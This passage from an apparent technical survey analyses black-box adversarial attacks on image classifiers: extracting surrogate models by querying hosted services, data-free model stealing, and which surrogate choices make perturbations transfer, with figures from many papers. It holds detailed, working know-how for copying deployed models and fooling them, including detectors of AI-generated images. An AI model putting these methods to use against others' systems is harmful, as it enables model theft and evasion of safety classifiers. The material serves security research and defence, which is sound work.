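Papernot and colleagues tested the method on models hosted by three companies: MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They uploaded the MNIST training images, let each service choose and train a model, and then attacked that model through its prediction interface. They used only the hard labels, although Amazon also returned probabilities. From the surrogate they made 10,000 perturbed test images with FGSM at ε = 0.3 and counted the share that the hosted model misclassified:

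| Target | Starting images | Queries | Success with a neural surrogate | Success with a logistic-regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 150 from MNIST | 9,600 | 84.2% | – |
| MetaMind | 100 drawn on a laptop trackpad | 6,400 | 78.7% | – |
| Amazon | 100 from MNIST | 800 | 87.4% | 96.2% |
| Amazon, both refinements | 100 from MNIST | 2,000 | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Amazon | 100 from MNIST | 6,400 | 96.8% | 96.4% |
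| Google | 100 from MNIST | 800 | 84.5% | 88.9% |
| Google, both refinements | 100 from MNIST | 2,000 | 91.6% | 97.7% |
| Google | 100 from MNIST | 6,400 | 97.2% | 92.1% |

(The MetaMind query counts follow from the formula, with six rounds.)

The hosted models classified 92% to 95% of unaltered images correctly, so errors they would have made without the attack add little more than one percentage point to these rates. The trackpad result is the most striking because the attacker had no MNIST images when building the surrogate, and the surrogate classified only 67% of test digits correctly.

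Even so, these were easy targets. Amazon's documentation revealed that its model was a logistic regression, which is linear, so the effects of many small changes add up exactly. The perturbations were also large, up to three tenths of the brightness range per pixel, and the attacks were untargeted. As ε grew, MetaMind's model labelled most perturbed digits as fours or eights, regardless of the original digit, so the test is no evidence that an attacker could have chosen the wrong label. On a locally trained classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign, success at ε = 0.3 was between 64% and 69%, from 500 or 1,000 starting images. By the formula, that took 32,000 to 64,000 queries.

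### Static distillation

Xiao and colleagues used a simpler scheme, static distillation, to build the surrogate that AdvGAN trains against. The attacker gathers images that do not overlap with the target's training set, queries the target with them, and trains the surrogate to reproduce the target's outputs. As in knowledge distillation, training minimises the cross-entropy between the target's output p(x) and the surrogate's output q(x), averaged over images from all classes. The attacker then freezes the surrogate and trains the generator and discriminator as before, with the surrogate in the target's place. In the earlier example of a three that should be classified as an eight, the term ∇s₃ − ∇s₈ now comes from the surrogate's scores. The generator gets better at attacking the target only to the extent that this difference points in roughly the same direction for the target.

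Unlike Papernot's method, static distillation generates no new images. It trains the surrogate only on ordinary images, and the objective doesn't require the surrogate to match the target on perturbed ones. On most targets, AdvGAN's success rate with static distillation was far below its semi-white-box rate. Xiao and colleagues therefore also developed dynamic distillation, which continues training the surrogate on the target's outputs for perturbed images.

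### What soft labels add

If a linear model that separates sevens from threes returns the probability p that an image is a seven, an attacker can compute the model's score for that image, s = ln(p / (1 − p)). Since s = w·x + b, each answer gives one linear equation in the 784 weights and the constant b. An attacker who queries 785 images whose equations are independent can solve for all of these values and get an exact copy of the model. If the model returns only a hard label, "seven" or "three", each query reveals only whether s is positive or negative.

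Deep networks are harder to copy. Papernot and colleagues mention an earlier attack by Tramèr and others that took 108,200 queries to recover the 2,225 parameters of a network with one small hidden layer. Their surrogates had over 100,000 parameters but needed 2,000 queries, because they only had to resemble the target.

Soft labels help with resemblance too. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the surrogate's logit for class i is qᵢ − pᵢ, and training moves each logit the opposite way. Suppose that the target and the surrogate give these probabilities for one image:

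| Class | Target | Surrogate | Derivative with the soft label | Derivative with the hard label "seven" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 75% | 70% | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| One | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Nine | 5% | 20% | +0.15 | +0.20 |

The soft label correctly raises the surrogate's logit for "one", while the hard label lowers it because it treats every other class as equally wrong. Hard labels for enough images near the boundary between sevens and ones would correct this, but would require more queries.

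Many services return partial output, such as the few most likely classes with their probabilities. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, tested this on an ImageNet classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. They queried it with some 130,000 images, about a tenth of the public ImageNet training set, and measured top-five agreement, a looser measure that considers each model's five most likely classes. One surrogate scored 84.2% when it learned from all 1,000 probabilities and 84.5% when it learned from the five largest, so hiding the other 995 gave no protection.

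In the same experiment, a network with the same architecture scored 83.0% after learning from ImageNet's own labels, without any queries. Using 130,000 queries added only between one and two percentage points, because two competent models for the same task already agree on most ordinary images.

### Surrogates without real data

All of these methods rely on images that resemble the ones the target was built to classify. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) measured how much this resemblance matters. The target classified CIFAR-10 images with 95.5% accuracy. A surrogate trained on the target's answers to images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, reached 93.5%. The best surrogate reached 66.6% with photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, and 37.2% with MNIST digits. The resemblance matters less for easier tasks. When the target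 classified house numbers, a surrogate trained on its answers to random inputs reached 84%.

An attacker without suitable images can train a generator to invent the queries. It works differently from AdvGAN's generator. It turns random noise z into a whole image, which need not look like anything, and the attacker uses its images only to train the surrogate. *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* (2019) describes a forerunner for compressing models when the original data are missing. The black-box versions play the following game between the surrogate q and the generator G:

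min over q, max over G of E[ L( p(G(z)), q(G(z)) ) ]

Here L measures the disagreement between target and surrogate. The generator is trained to produce images on which the two differ. The target labels those images, and the surrogate trains on them until it agrees with the target, so the generator must then produce new ones. Unlike an ordinary GAN, which learns to imitate a fixed set of real images, this generator has no such set, and its goal changes whenever the surrogate improves.

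The generator is hard to update because the disagreement between the surrogate and the target depends on both models' outputs. Part of the disagreement's gradient therefore passes through the target, and a black-box attacker cannot compute that part.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, do without it. Their generator minimises e^(−d), where d is the distance between the surrogate's output and the target's. This loss is 1 when the outputs match and approaches 0 as they diverge. They do not explain how they handle the target's part of the gradient, but presumably they treat the target's output as a constant and differentiate only through the surrogate. With this loss alone, the generator might produce images of only a few classes, so they give it a separate branch for each class and add a loss that is lower when the surrogate assigns a branch's images to that branch's class.

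Kariyappa and colleagues and Truong and colleagues spend extra queries to estimate the missing gradient. They shift an invented image x by a small distance h in m random directions u₁ to u_m and record how the disagreement changes. For an image with k pixel values and directions of length 1, the estimate is

ĝ = (k/m) · Σᵢ [ L(x + h·uᵢ) − L(x) ] / h · uᵢ

Each estimate takes m + 1 queries. The attacker estimates the gradient for the image, which has only 3,072 pixel values in CIFAR-10, because the generator has millions of parameters and estimating their gradient directly would take too many queries. The attacker then uses the chain rule to compute the gradient for the generator's parameters, without querying the target again. Truong and colleagues found that even rough estimates trained the generator well enough.

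Kariyappa and colleagues measure the disagreement between surrogate and target with the KL divergence, whose gradient shrinks as the surrogate's outputs approach the target's, leaving the generator with little to learn from. Truong and colleagues use the absolute differences between the two models' logits, whose gradient does not shrink in this way. The target returns only probabilities, but the logarithm of each probability equals its logit minus a constant shared by all classes, so an attacker can recover the logits up to that constant.

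### What the invented queries cost

Kariyappa and colleagues trained surrogates on four image datasets that reached 0.91 to 0.99 times the target's accuracy. On those four datasets, surrogates trained with Jacobian-based augmentation, which had done well on MNIST, reached 0.13 to 0.69 times the target's accuracy. Truong and colleagues reached 0.99 times the target's accuracy on SVHN with 2 million queries, and 0.92 times on CIFAR-10 with 20 million.

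These budgets look very different next to another result from Jagielski and colleagues. They gave the attacker all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images without labels, and let the surrogate learn from a few labels bought from the target and from its own guesses for the rest:

| CIFAR-10 attack | Images available | Queries | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Target's training images, unlabelled | 250 | 88.0% |
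| Jagielski and colleagues | Target's training images, unlabelled | 4,000 | 93.3% |
| Truong and colleagues | None | 20 million | About 88% |

Both targets were about 95.5% accurate. Having the right images cut the number of queries the attacker needed by a factor of 80,000. Few attackers will have the target's own training images, but even a few real images help. With 100 training examples, Kariyappa and colleagues raised their surrogates' accuracy to 0.97–1.0 times the target's and reduced queries by a factor of 2 to 24.

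Zhou and colleagues measured attack success. They used an iterated FGSM and counted only images that the target classified correctly beforehand. For comparison they attacked through an ordinary surrogate trained on the real training set:

| Target | Surrogate trained on real data | DaST, soft labels | DaST, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local MNIST network | 85.7% | 96.4% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 network (VGG-16) | 59.2% | 59.7% | 28.4% |
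| MNIST model hosted on Microsoft Azure | 66.3% | 96.4% | 98.4% |

These attacks are untargeted. When the attacker chose which wrong class the model should predict, the soft-label version succeeded on 57.2% of images for the local MNIST network and 20.2% for CIFAR-10.

Soft labels outperformed hard labels by about 30 percentage points on the two local targets but did slightly worse on Azure. The Azure model came from a tutorial and was only 91.9% accurate, and Zhou and colleagues believe that the soft-label surrogate overfitted to it. The soft-label attack did level off sooner, after 2 million queries rather than 20 million.

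For most attackers, building a surrogate with twenty million queries is less efficient than attacking the model directly. In the same tests, an attack that searches for each perturbation using only hard labels and no surrogate fooled the Azure model on every image, with perturbations of similar size and about 671 queries per image. The surrogate needs fewer queries in total only after some 30,000 images. Zhou and colleagues point out that the surrogate's queries are all different, so a defender would find them harder to spot than the direct attack's hundreds of near-copies of one picture.

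Later attacks need less access to the model. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) reports that newer methods no longer estimate gradients and that one, by Sanyal and others, works with hard labels. That method starts from synthetic images of random shapes on coloured backgrounds, so it is not strictly data-free. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) describes a hard-label attack that uses no real data and 45,000 queries. Two earlier attacks beat it by 6% to 9.5%, but they used 8 million queries, nearly 180 times as many.

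An attacker can also train the surrogate on images from off-the-shelf diffusion models, which turn noise into realistic pictures, as in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025). With 10,000 queries, an untargeted attack succeeded on 68.8% of images, and with 200,000 on 99.3%, apparently on CIFAR-10. Even 200,000 queries is a hundredth of the number Truong and colleagues used, but the saving comes from the real photographs on which the diffusion model was trained.

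Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) defines transferability as the share of perturbed images fooling the surrogate that also fool the target, while Papernot and colleagues counted every perturbed image. *Attackers Can Do Better* also notes that papers use different attacks and perturbation strengths, with no agreed limit on either.

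### Accuracy is not agreement

Accuracy is the usual measure of a surrogate's quality, but it compares the surrogate with the true labels and not with the target. Jagielski and colleagues separate accuracy from fidelity, or agreement, which also requires the surrogate to reproduce the target's mistakes. Suppose that a target classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and that an attacker can choose between two surrogates:

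| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 900 images that the target gets right | 880 | 870 |
| Correct on the 100 images that the target gets wrong | 60 | 0 |
| Same wrong answer as the target | 30 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 87% |
| Agreement | 91% | 96% |

A is a better classifier than the target, so someone who just wants a free classifier should take it. An attacker who wants to fool the target would normally prefer B, because B's class boundaries are closer to the target's, including where the target's are wrong.

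A surrogate's accuracy has been an unreliable guide to how well its attacks work. Zhou and colleagues' soft-label surrogate for CIFAR-10 was only 25% accurate, yet its attacks worked as well as those from the surrogate trained on real data. It also can't have agreed with the target on many ordinary images. The two can agree only where the surrogate is right or the target is wrong, so if the target was 90% accurate, they agreed on at most 35% of images.

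Papernot and colleagues likewise concluded from the traffic signs that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated. A surrogate with 60% accuracy did as well as others with 71%. On MNIST, they tested nine surrogates with different architectures. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 83% and attack success from 43% to 76%, with a correlation of about 0.88. But the three surrogates that scored lowest on both had no convolutional layers, and the one that scored highest on both had the target's architecture. Among the other five, more accurate surrogates did not attack better.

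In the diffusion-model experiment, the surrogate's accuracy and attack success both rose as the number of queries grew. Accuracy rose only from 84.2% to 87.8%, while attack success rose by 30 percentage points, so judging the surrogate by its accuracy would have missed most of the improvement.

A surrogate usually can't match the target model perfectly. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some small networks have behaviour that appears only in a tiny part of the input space, which an attacker can find only by trying nearly every input. With 256 brightness levels, a network with just 15 hidden units can require roughly a trillion (256⁵) queries. They also recovered the weights of networks with a single hidden layer directly, but that attack needs the raw logits to 64-bit precision.

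For trained networks, the randomness of training sets a lower ceiling. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained surrogates for a classifier of clothing images (Fashion-MNIST), with the same data and settings, and varied only the random starting weights and the order of the images:

| Inputs | Agreement, different random choices | Agreement, same random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.4% | 93.7% |
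| Images perturbed with FGSM | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Random noise | 60.2% | 65.7% |

Even with identical random choices, tiny variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic made the models differ. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) still cites 93.4% as the highest agreement that an attacker with the full training data had achieved in that study. Agreement on perturbed images matters more to someone attacking the target. Models trained with the same data and settings but different random choices disagreed on about one ordinary image in fifteen and one perturbed image in three. With the same random choices, they still disagreed on about one perturbed image in four.

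## How much of the attack is lost, and which mismatches cost most?

An attack can lose a little or nearly all of its effectiveness when the surrogate has learned only from ordinary images. Xiao and colleagues attacked the same five targets both with the targets' own gradients and with generators trained through static distillation. They gave the surrogate the architecture of model C, one of the MNIST targets.

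| Target | Same architecture as the surrogate? | Success with the target's gradients | Success with static distillation | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | No | 97.9% | 30.7% | 67.2 |
| MNIST, model B | No | 97.1% | 66.6% | 30.5 |
| MNIST, model C | Yes | 98.3% | 87.3% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | Not stated | 94.7% | 10.3% | 84.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | Not stated | 99.3% | 13.3% | 86.0 |

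In their text, Xiao and colleagues report attack success rates with static distillation of 30% on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, the lowest figures for each dataset. The mean over the three MNIST models is 61.5%, but the rates vary so widely that the mean doesn't describe any of the models well.

### Does the matching architecture explain model C?

Model C was by far the easiest target to attack through a surrogate with its own architecture. The shared architecture would explain this, because two networks with the same layers, trained to give the same answers, probably rely on similar features of an image, so a perturbation that disrupts one should disrupt the other. Attacks that used the target's own gradients also gave no sign that C was weaker, since their success rates on the three models were within 1.2 percentage points of each other.

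Three targets are too few to establish this, though. Xiao and colleagues report one figure per target, with no repeated training runs, and they didn't hold the targets' other properties fixed. Model B, like A, differs from the surrogate in architecture, yet the attack succeeded on B more than twice as often as on A. The gap between A and B (35.9 points) is larger than the gap between B and C (20.7 points), so something besides an exact match must have mattered. B's architecture may resemble the surrogate's more closely than A's does, or some models may be easier to fool.

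Some evidence suggests that C was easier to fool. In a separate test, Xiao and colleagues trained generators on each undefended model and tried the perturbations on adversarially trained versions of that model. The architectures matched in all three cases, so the attack on C had no special advantage, but the perturbations succeeded on 12.6% to 18.7% of images for C and only 5.6% to 8.0% for A and B. FGSM did not show this pattern, so C may be susceptible to AdvGAN's perturbations in particular.

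Separating the two explanations would take surrogates with all three architectures, each tested against all three targets. If architecture matters, attacks on each target should work best through the surrogate that shares its architecture. If C is just an easy target, it should be the easiest of the three to attack whichever surrogate is used.

### Were the CIFAR-10 attacks working at all?

The two CIFAR-10 networks misclassified 7.6% and 5.0% of unaltered images, so much of the 10.3% and 13.3% attack success rates could be errors they would have made anyway. That depends on whether the attacks were targeted, as the paper implies, and whether images already in the target class counted as successes.

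CIFAR-10 has the same number of test images in each of its ten classes. If images already in the target class count, a targeted attack that changes nothing scores 10%, averaged over the ten possible target classes. If they don't count, it scores only about a ninth of the network's error rate, because the network's mistakes are spread over nine wrong classes. An untargeted attack that changes nothing scores the full error rate.

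| What the success rate counts | Rate with no attack (ResNet-32 / Wide ResNet-34) | Increase due to the attack, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, all images | 10% / 10% | 0.3 / 3.3 |
| Targeted, without images of the chosen class | 0.8% / 0.6% | 9.5 / 12.7 |
| Untargeted, all images | 7.6% / 5.0% | 2.7 / 8.3 |

The attack on ResNet-32 did almost nothing under the first rule and worked on about one image in ten under the second. The same uncertainty affects the MNIST results, but less. If the 30.7% for model A includes images of the chosen class, the attack succeeded on about 23% of the others.

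It is also unclear which surrogate produced the CIFAR-10 figures, because Xiao and colleagues name only model C's architecture. If they used that design for both datasets, a network also used for handwritten digits had to imitate networks with more than thirty layers. The results would then be a poor guide to how well static distillation works with a more suitable surrogate.

The bound was also tighter on CIFAR-10, where the generator could change each pixel by only about a tenth as much as on MNIST. This was enough for a generator that used the target's own gradients, but it leaves less room for error when the gradients come from another model. The drop from MNIST to CIFAR-10 therefore combines a harder task, a tighter bound and possibly a worse surrogate, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

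### Architecture and size

Wang and colleagues' benchmark tests the effect of architecture more cleanly because it uses the same surrogate, images and perturbation bound against every target. The table extends their untargeted results for ResNet-50 to more targets and adds two refinements of iterated FGSM. With momentum, each step follows a running average of the gradients so far. Variance tuning also corrects each gradient using the gradients at nearby images.

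| Target | Type | Iterated FGSM | With momentum | With momentum and variance tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | Convolutional | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 36.5% | 57.9% | 70.8% |
| MobileNet-v2 | Convolutional | 33.6% | 53.4% | 66.9% |
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 17.7% | 37.4% | 57.3% |
| Swin | Transformer | 15.7% | 28.1% | 53.5% |
| Visformer | Transformer | 14.4% | 26.2% | 54.5% |
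| PiT | Transformer | 11.7% | 22.5% | 47.0% |
| ViT | Transformer | 7.5% | 14.5% | 31.9% |

On average, iterated FGSM fooled the other convolutional networks on 29% of images and the transformers on 12%. With both refinements, the averages rose to 65% and 47%. The success rate was thus 17 or 18 percentage points lower on the transformers in each case. The division between the two families is not sharp, since Inception-v3 was barely easier to fool than Swin with the basic attack. ViT, the plainest transformer of the four, was the hardest to fool throughout.

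Improving the attack raised success by about 35 points on both families, roughly twice the drop from changing family. Much of iterated FGSM's loss in transfer therefore comes from fitting the perturbation too closely to one model. A comparison with single-step FGSM supports this. One step fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and VGG-16 on 54.6%. Ten smaller steps raised success on ResNet-50 to 99.6% but lowered it on VGG-16 to 36.5%. A generator trained for a long time on one surrogate may overfit in the same way, but these attacks perturb each image separately, so they are not direct evidence about generators.

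Differences in size seem to matter less than differences in design. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, used small networks to attack larger ones and highlight strong transfer from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201, from EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7, and from ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base. EfficientNet-B7 has 66.7 million parameters, more than twelve times as many as B0. Perturbations made on EfficientNet also transferred well to MobileNetV3, which they attribute to shared design elements.

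This fits the idea that architectures can resemble each other to different degrees, which could also explain the gap between AdvGAN's models A and B. But the surrogates were all small models within their architecture families, so the results do not show whether a larger surrogate would have done better.

### Training data

An attacker who does not know the target's architecture usually does not know its training data either, and most experiments change both at once. *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) varies architecture and training data separately. Its targets are detectors that decide whether an image is a photograph or the output of a diffusion model. Each detector passes the image through all or part of a generative model and measures how much the reconstruction differs from the original. The paper combines three detection methods with images from four diffusion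 models to make twelve detectors, and tests each on 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images.

With full access to a detector, PGD with a bound of 8/255 reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. Perturbations made on one detector, the surrogate, were then tested on others. In one test, the surrogate used the same method as the target but was trained on images from a different diffusion model. In another, the surrogate was trained on the same images but used a different method. The paper concludes that the perturbations transferred widely in both tests, and does not claim that either mismatch weakens the attack more than the other.

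When both the method and the source of the training images could differ, the average accuracy for each pair of methods was between 49.3% and 52.0%. Half of the test images were real, so a detector that gives every image the same label scores 50%, and Jiang and colleagues found that the detectors were doing this. The scores therefore don't show that half the attack survived. When they fed the detectors pure noise, one labelled everything generated and another labelled everything real. An attacker who wants generated images to pass as photographs would get either all of them past a detector or none, depending on which label it defaults to.

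Random noise within the same bound did less damage, at least in some cases. With noise added to images from the FLUX model, two of the detectors still classified about 85% and 75% correctly, so the transferred perturbations were not acting merely as noise. But these detectors are unusually fragile. For one method, the attack changed the measured differences by about 90% of their original size. An ordinary classifier relies on much stronger signals, so a mismatch that hardly matters for these detectors could weaken an attack on an ordinary classifier much more.

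For image classifiers, there is little evidence on how much a mismatch in data alone weakens the attack. Papernot and colleagues' attack on MetaMind's model did slightly worse when it started from trackpad drawings instead of MNIST images, but it also used fewer queries, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

In AdvGAN's case, even the size of the mismatch is uncertain. Xiao and colleagues write that the surrogate's images do not overlap with the target's training data when they describe the method, but with AdvGAN's training data when they describe the experiments. The second description would allow the surrogate and the target to share images. Xiao and colleagues also do not report how many images they trained the surrogate on.

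### How the surrogate learns from its data

Two surrogates with the same architecture and training images can still differ greatly in how well their attacks transfer. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 in different ways, three times each. They made adversarial examples on these surrogates with PGD and used them to attack ResNet-50, VGG-16, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. The table shows the average success over the four targets with a perturbation bound of 8/255, as in Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.

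| Training of the surrogate | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81% | 46% |
| Cutout, mild | 80% | 42% |
| Cutout, strong | 65% | 21% |
| CutMix, mild | 48% | 13% |
| CutMix, strong | 19% | 3% |
| Label smoothing, mild | 50% | 11% |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 60% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | 97% | 78% |
| SAM with a penalty on input gradients | 98% | 87% |

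Developers use Cutout, CutMix and label smoothing to make classifiers more accurate on new images, but all three made these classifiers worse surrogates. Cutout blanks out a random part of each training image and leaves the label alone. CutMix pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. Label smoothing moves some of the label's probability, here 10%, from the correct class to the others. Mild Cutout did little harm, while the two techniques that change the labels did much more, even at their mildest settings.

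Training the surrogate with SAM, which keeps a network's loss low when its parameters change slightly, made the attacks much more successful. Also penalizing the gradients of the logits with respect to the input helped further. Zhang and colleagues attribute these differences to how steady the surrogate's gradient is and how closely it matches the target's.

Changing only the surrogate's training method moved average untargeted success from 19% to 98%. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, success rates on the easiest and hardest targets differed by 29 points with iterated FGSM and 39 points with variance tuning. The two studies used different datasets and bounds, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a badly trained surrogate can reduce an attacker's success at least as much as one with the wrong architecture. The attacker also controls the training method, but may be unable to find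 out the target's architecture.

Success also depends heavily on the attacker's goal. With standard surrogates, it fell from 81% when any wrong class counted to 46% when the attacker had to produce a particular one. Pushing an image out of its class on two different models is easier than pushing it into the same wrong class on both.

Compared with these figures, AdvGAN's results on CIFAR-10 look poor even for a targeted attack. With the same bound, a standard ResNet-18 surrogate gave 46% targeted success on average, while AdvGAN with static distillation reached 10.3% and 13.3%. Such a large loss is therefore not inevitable. But Zhang and colleagues trained their surrogates on the same images and labels as their targets and used PGD to find a separate perturbation for each image, so AdvGAN's lower rates could come from its surrogate, its data, its generator or some combination of these.

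### Soft labels and temperature

An attacker who distils the surrogate must also decide how to use the target's probabilities, including what temperature to set and how much weight to give the true labels. *Teach Me to Trick* (Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri, 2025) tested these two settings by distilling two CIFAR-10 classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, into one ResNet-18 surrogate. The surrogate was then used to attack a third classifier, GoogLeNet, with two single-step attacks and PGD. Because the surrogate was not trained on GoogLeNet's outputs, the experiment measures how well the perturbations transfer in general, not how well the surrogate copied the target.

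Pradhan and colleagues tested three attacks using surrogates trained with two learning rates, two ways of combining the teachers and two weights for the true labels. Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 lowered attack success in all 24 comparisons, by between 1 and 12 percentage points. The surrogates' accuracy never differed by more than one point between temperatures, so accuracy was again a poor guide to attack success.

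Pradhan and colleagues suggest that too much softening hides the boundaries between classes. Another possible cause is that their formulas in *Teach Me to Trick* apply the temperature only to the teachers' outputs, whereas Hinton and colleagues applied it to both teacher and student. A student trained to match softened probabilities with its own unsoftened output learns to be less confident than its teacher. Label smoothing also lowers a network's confidence, and it made poor surrogates in Zhang and colleagues' tests. If the code follows the formulas, the experiment shows the harm of softening only the teachers' outputs and is weak evidence about temperature in ordinary distillation.

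The paper's tables don't fully support its abstract's claim that including true labels significantly improves transfer. Giving the labels a weight of 0.3 raised attack success in 6 of 24 comparisons, lowered it in 12 and left it unchanged in 6. The best surrogate used true labels and reached 95% success with PGD. But at a lower learning rate, with the other settings unchanged, true labels made the surrogate slightly worse under all three attacks.

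Yang and colleagues argued in 2022 that soft labels, which they call dark knowledge, make better surrogates. The temperature result is a reason to avoid a high temperature when distilling a surrogate, but it doesn't contradict their claim, because probabilities at temperature 1 are soft labels too. Testing the claim would require a surrogate trained on hard labels alone, and all of Pradhan and colleagues' surrogates learned mainly from soft ones.

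The small loss in this study is also a poor guide to attacks with subtler perturbations. PGD succeeded on every image when it used GoogLeNet's own gradients, so the best surrogate lost only five percentage points. But the root-mean-square change in pixel values was about 25 levels out of 255, three times the largest change that Xiao and colleagues allowed on CIFAR-10. Pradhan and colleagues report no test with random noise of that size, which might by itself fool GoogLeNet on some images.

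### Robust surrogates

Adversarially training a surrogate can make targeted attacks transfer better, even though it makes the surrogate itself harder to attack. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it raised targeted success from 46% to 60%. The gain was larger on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with ResNet-50 surrogates and a perturbation bound of 16/255. Targeted success rose from 33.6% to 84.7% against VGG-16 and from 19.5% to 88.3% against MobileNet-v2.

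The benefit of adversarial training depends on the size of the perturbations used. Small perturbations improved the surrogate, but as Zhang and colleagues made them larger, attack success peaked and then declined. The best size varied with the dataset and the bound on the attack. Robust surrogates could also do worse than standard ones. With a bound of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, untargeted success against DenseNet-121 was 65.3% with robust surrogates, compared with 70.7% with standard ones.

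Awad and colleagues tested robust surrogates against robust targets as well as standard ones. They used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version, and perturbed 2,000 ImageNet images with a bound of 16/255. Their attack combines momentum with gradients averaged over 20 copies of the image, from nearly black to full brightness. They report the target's accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks:

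| Surrogates | Accuracy of robust targets | Accuracy of standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Switching from standard to robust surrogates lowered the target's accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the target was standard and by 34.9 points when it was robust. An attack therefore loses the most strength when the attacker uses a standard surrogate against a robust target.

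The contrast is starker after accounting for the errors the targets make without an attack. Robust convolutional networks of the kinds used as targets classified only about 59% to 69% of unaltered images correctly. If a typical robust target starts at 65%, the attack through standard surrogates reduced its correct answers by about a quarter, and the attack through robust surrogates reduced them by about four fifths.

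Awad and colleagues believe that adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same meaningful parts of an object. In one example, a robust DenseNet-121 recognised an ostrich by its head, body and legs, while the standard version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. Their explanation is plausible, but a few example images are weak evidence for it.

Part of the robust surrogates' advantage may come from other differences in training. Awad and colleagues used ready-made weights for the standard networks but did their own adversarial training for the robust ones, without data augmentation for the convolutional networks. Developers often train ready-made models with augmentation and label smoothing, which weakened surrogates considerably in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. It would be fairer to compare versions trained with the same settings, apart from the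 adversarial perturbations.

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Awad and colleagues limited the perturbations in adversarial training to 2 brightness levels out of 255, which is small by the usual standards. Their robust surrogates were probably only mildly robust, the kind Zhang and colleagues found most useful, so their results do not show that more robustness always makes a better surrogate.

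### Do the target's weaknesses pass to the surrogate?

An attacker who uses static distillation hopes that the surrogate and the target will fail on the same perturbed images. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, tested whether a student inherits its teacher's weaknesses. They trained a teacher on ImageNet, distilled it into a student, and trained a second student of the same architecture without a teacher. They then perturbed 5,000 test images with iterated FGSM to fool the teacher, and showed both students only the roughly 85% that succeeded.

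With a ResNet-50 teacher and ResNet-18 students, these images fooled the independent student 44.2% of the time and the distilled student 48% to 52% of the time, depending on the distillation method. The distilled student was also easier to fool when the teacher was VGG-19 and the students were VGG-11 or ResNet-18. Distillation made no clear difference when the teacher was a vision transformer and the students were convolutional, perhaps because the weaknesses don't pass easily between such different architectures.

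Ojha and colleagues also tested whether distillation had made the students easier to fool in general. They made perturbations using an unrelated ResNet-18 and tried them on the VGG-11 students. The distilled and independent students misclassified similar shares of these images, which suggests that the distilled ones had inherited weaknesses specific to their teacher.

In this experiment, Ojha and colleagues made perturbations on the teacher and tested them on the student, whereas a surrogate attacker makes them on the student to fool the teacher. Perturbations that transfer well in one direction may not transfer well in the other. Awad and colleagues found that perturbations from robust surrogates worked well on standard targets, but those from standard surrogates worked poorly on robust targets. A direct test would make perturbations on both students and compare how often they fool the teacher.

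Distillation also added little. The teacher's perturbations fooled the independent student, which was trained only on ImageNet's own labels, 44.2% of the time, and distillation raised that rate by 4 to 8 percentage points. If the same holds from student to teacher, as an attacker would need, someone who already has suitable labeled images would gain little from querying the target and distilling its answers. An attacker without labels would need those queries to train a surrogate at all.

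## Why does a mismatch between surrogate and target weaken the attack?

An attacker who uses a surrogate changes the pixels that matter to the surrogate, in the directions that affect it. The perturbation is weaker on the target to the extent that the target responds to other pixels, or responds to the same pixels in the opposite way. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived a formula that uses the input gradients of the two models to calculate how much of the attack's effect carries over to the target.

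### How much of the attack survives

Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at an image x, and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same image. A small perturbation δ changes the target's loss by about

ΔL ≈ δ · g

This first-order approximation treats the loss as a uniform slope around x. A white-box attacker with an L2 bound of ε gets the largest rise by moving a distance ε along g. An attacker who has only the surrogate moves the same distance along ĝ, so δ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖₂, and the target's loss rises by

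ΔL ≈ ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖₂ = ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is the gradient alignment of the two models. A white-box attack has a cosine of 1 and a rise of ε · ‖g‖₂, so the alignment is the fraction of that rise that remains when the attacker uses the surrogate.

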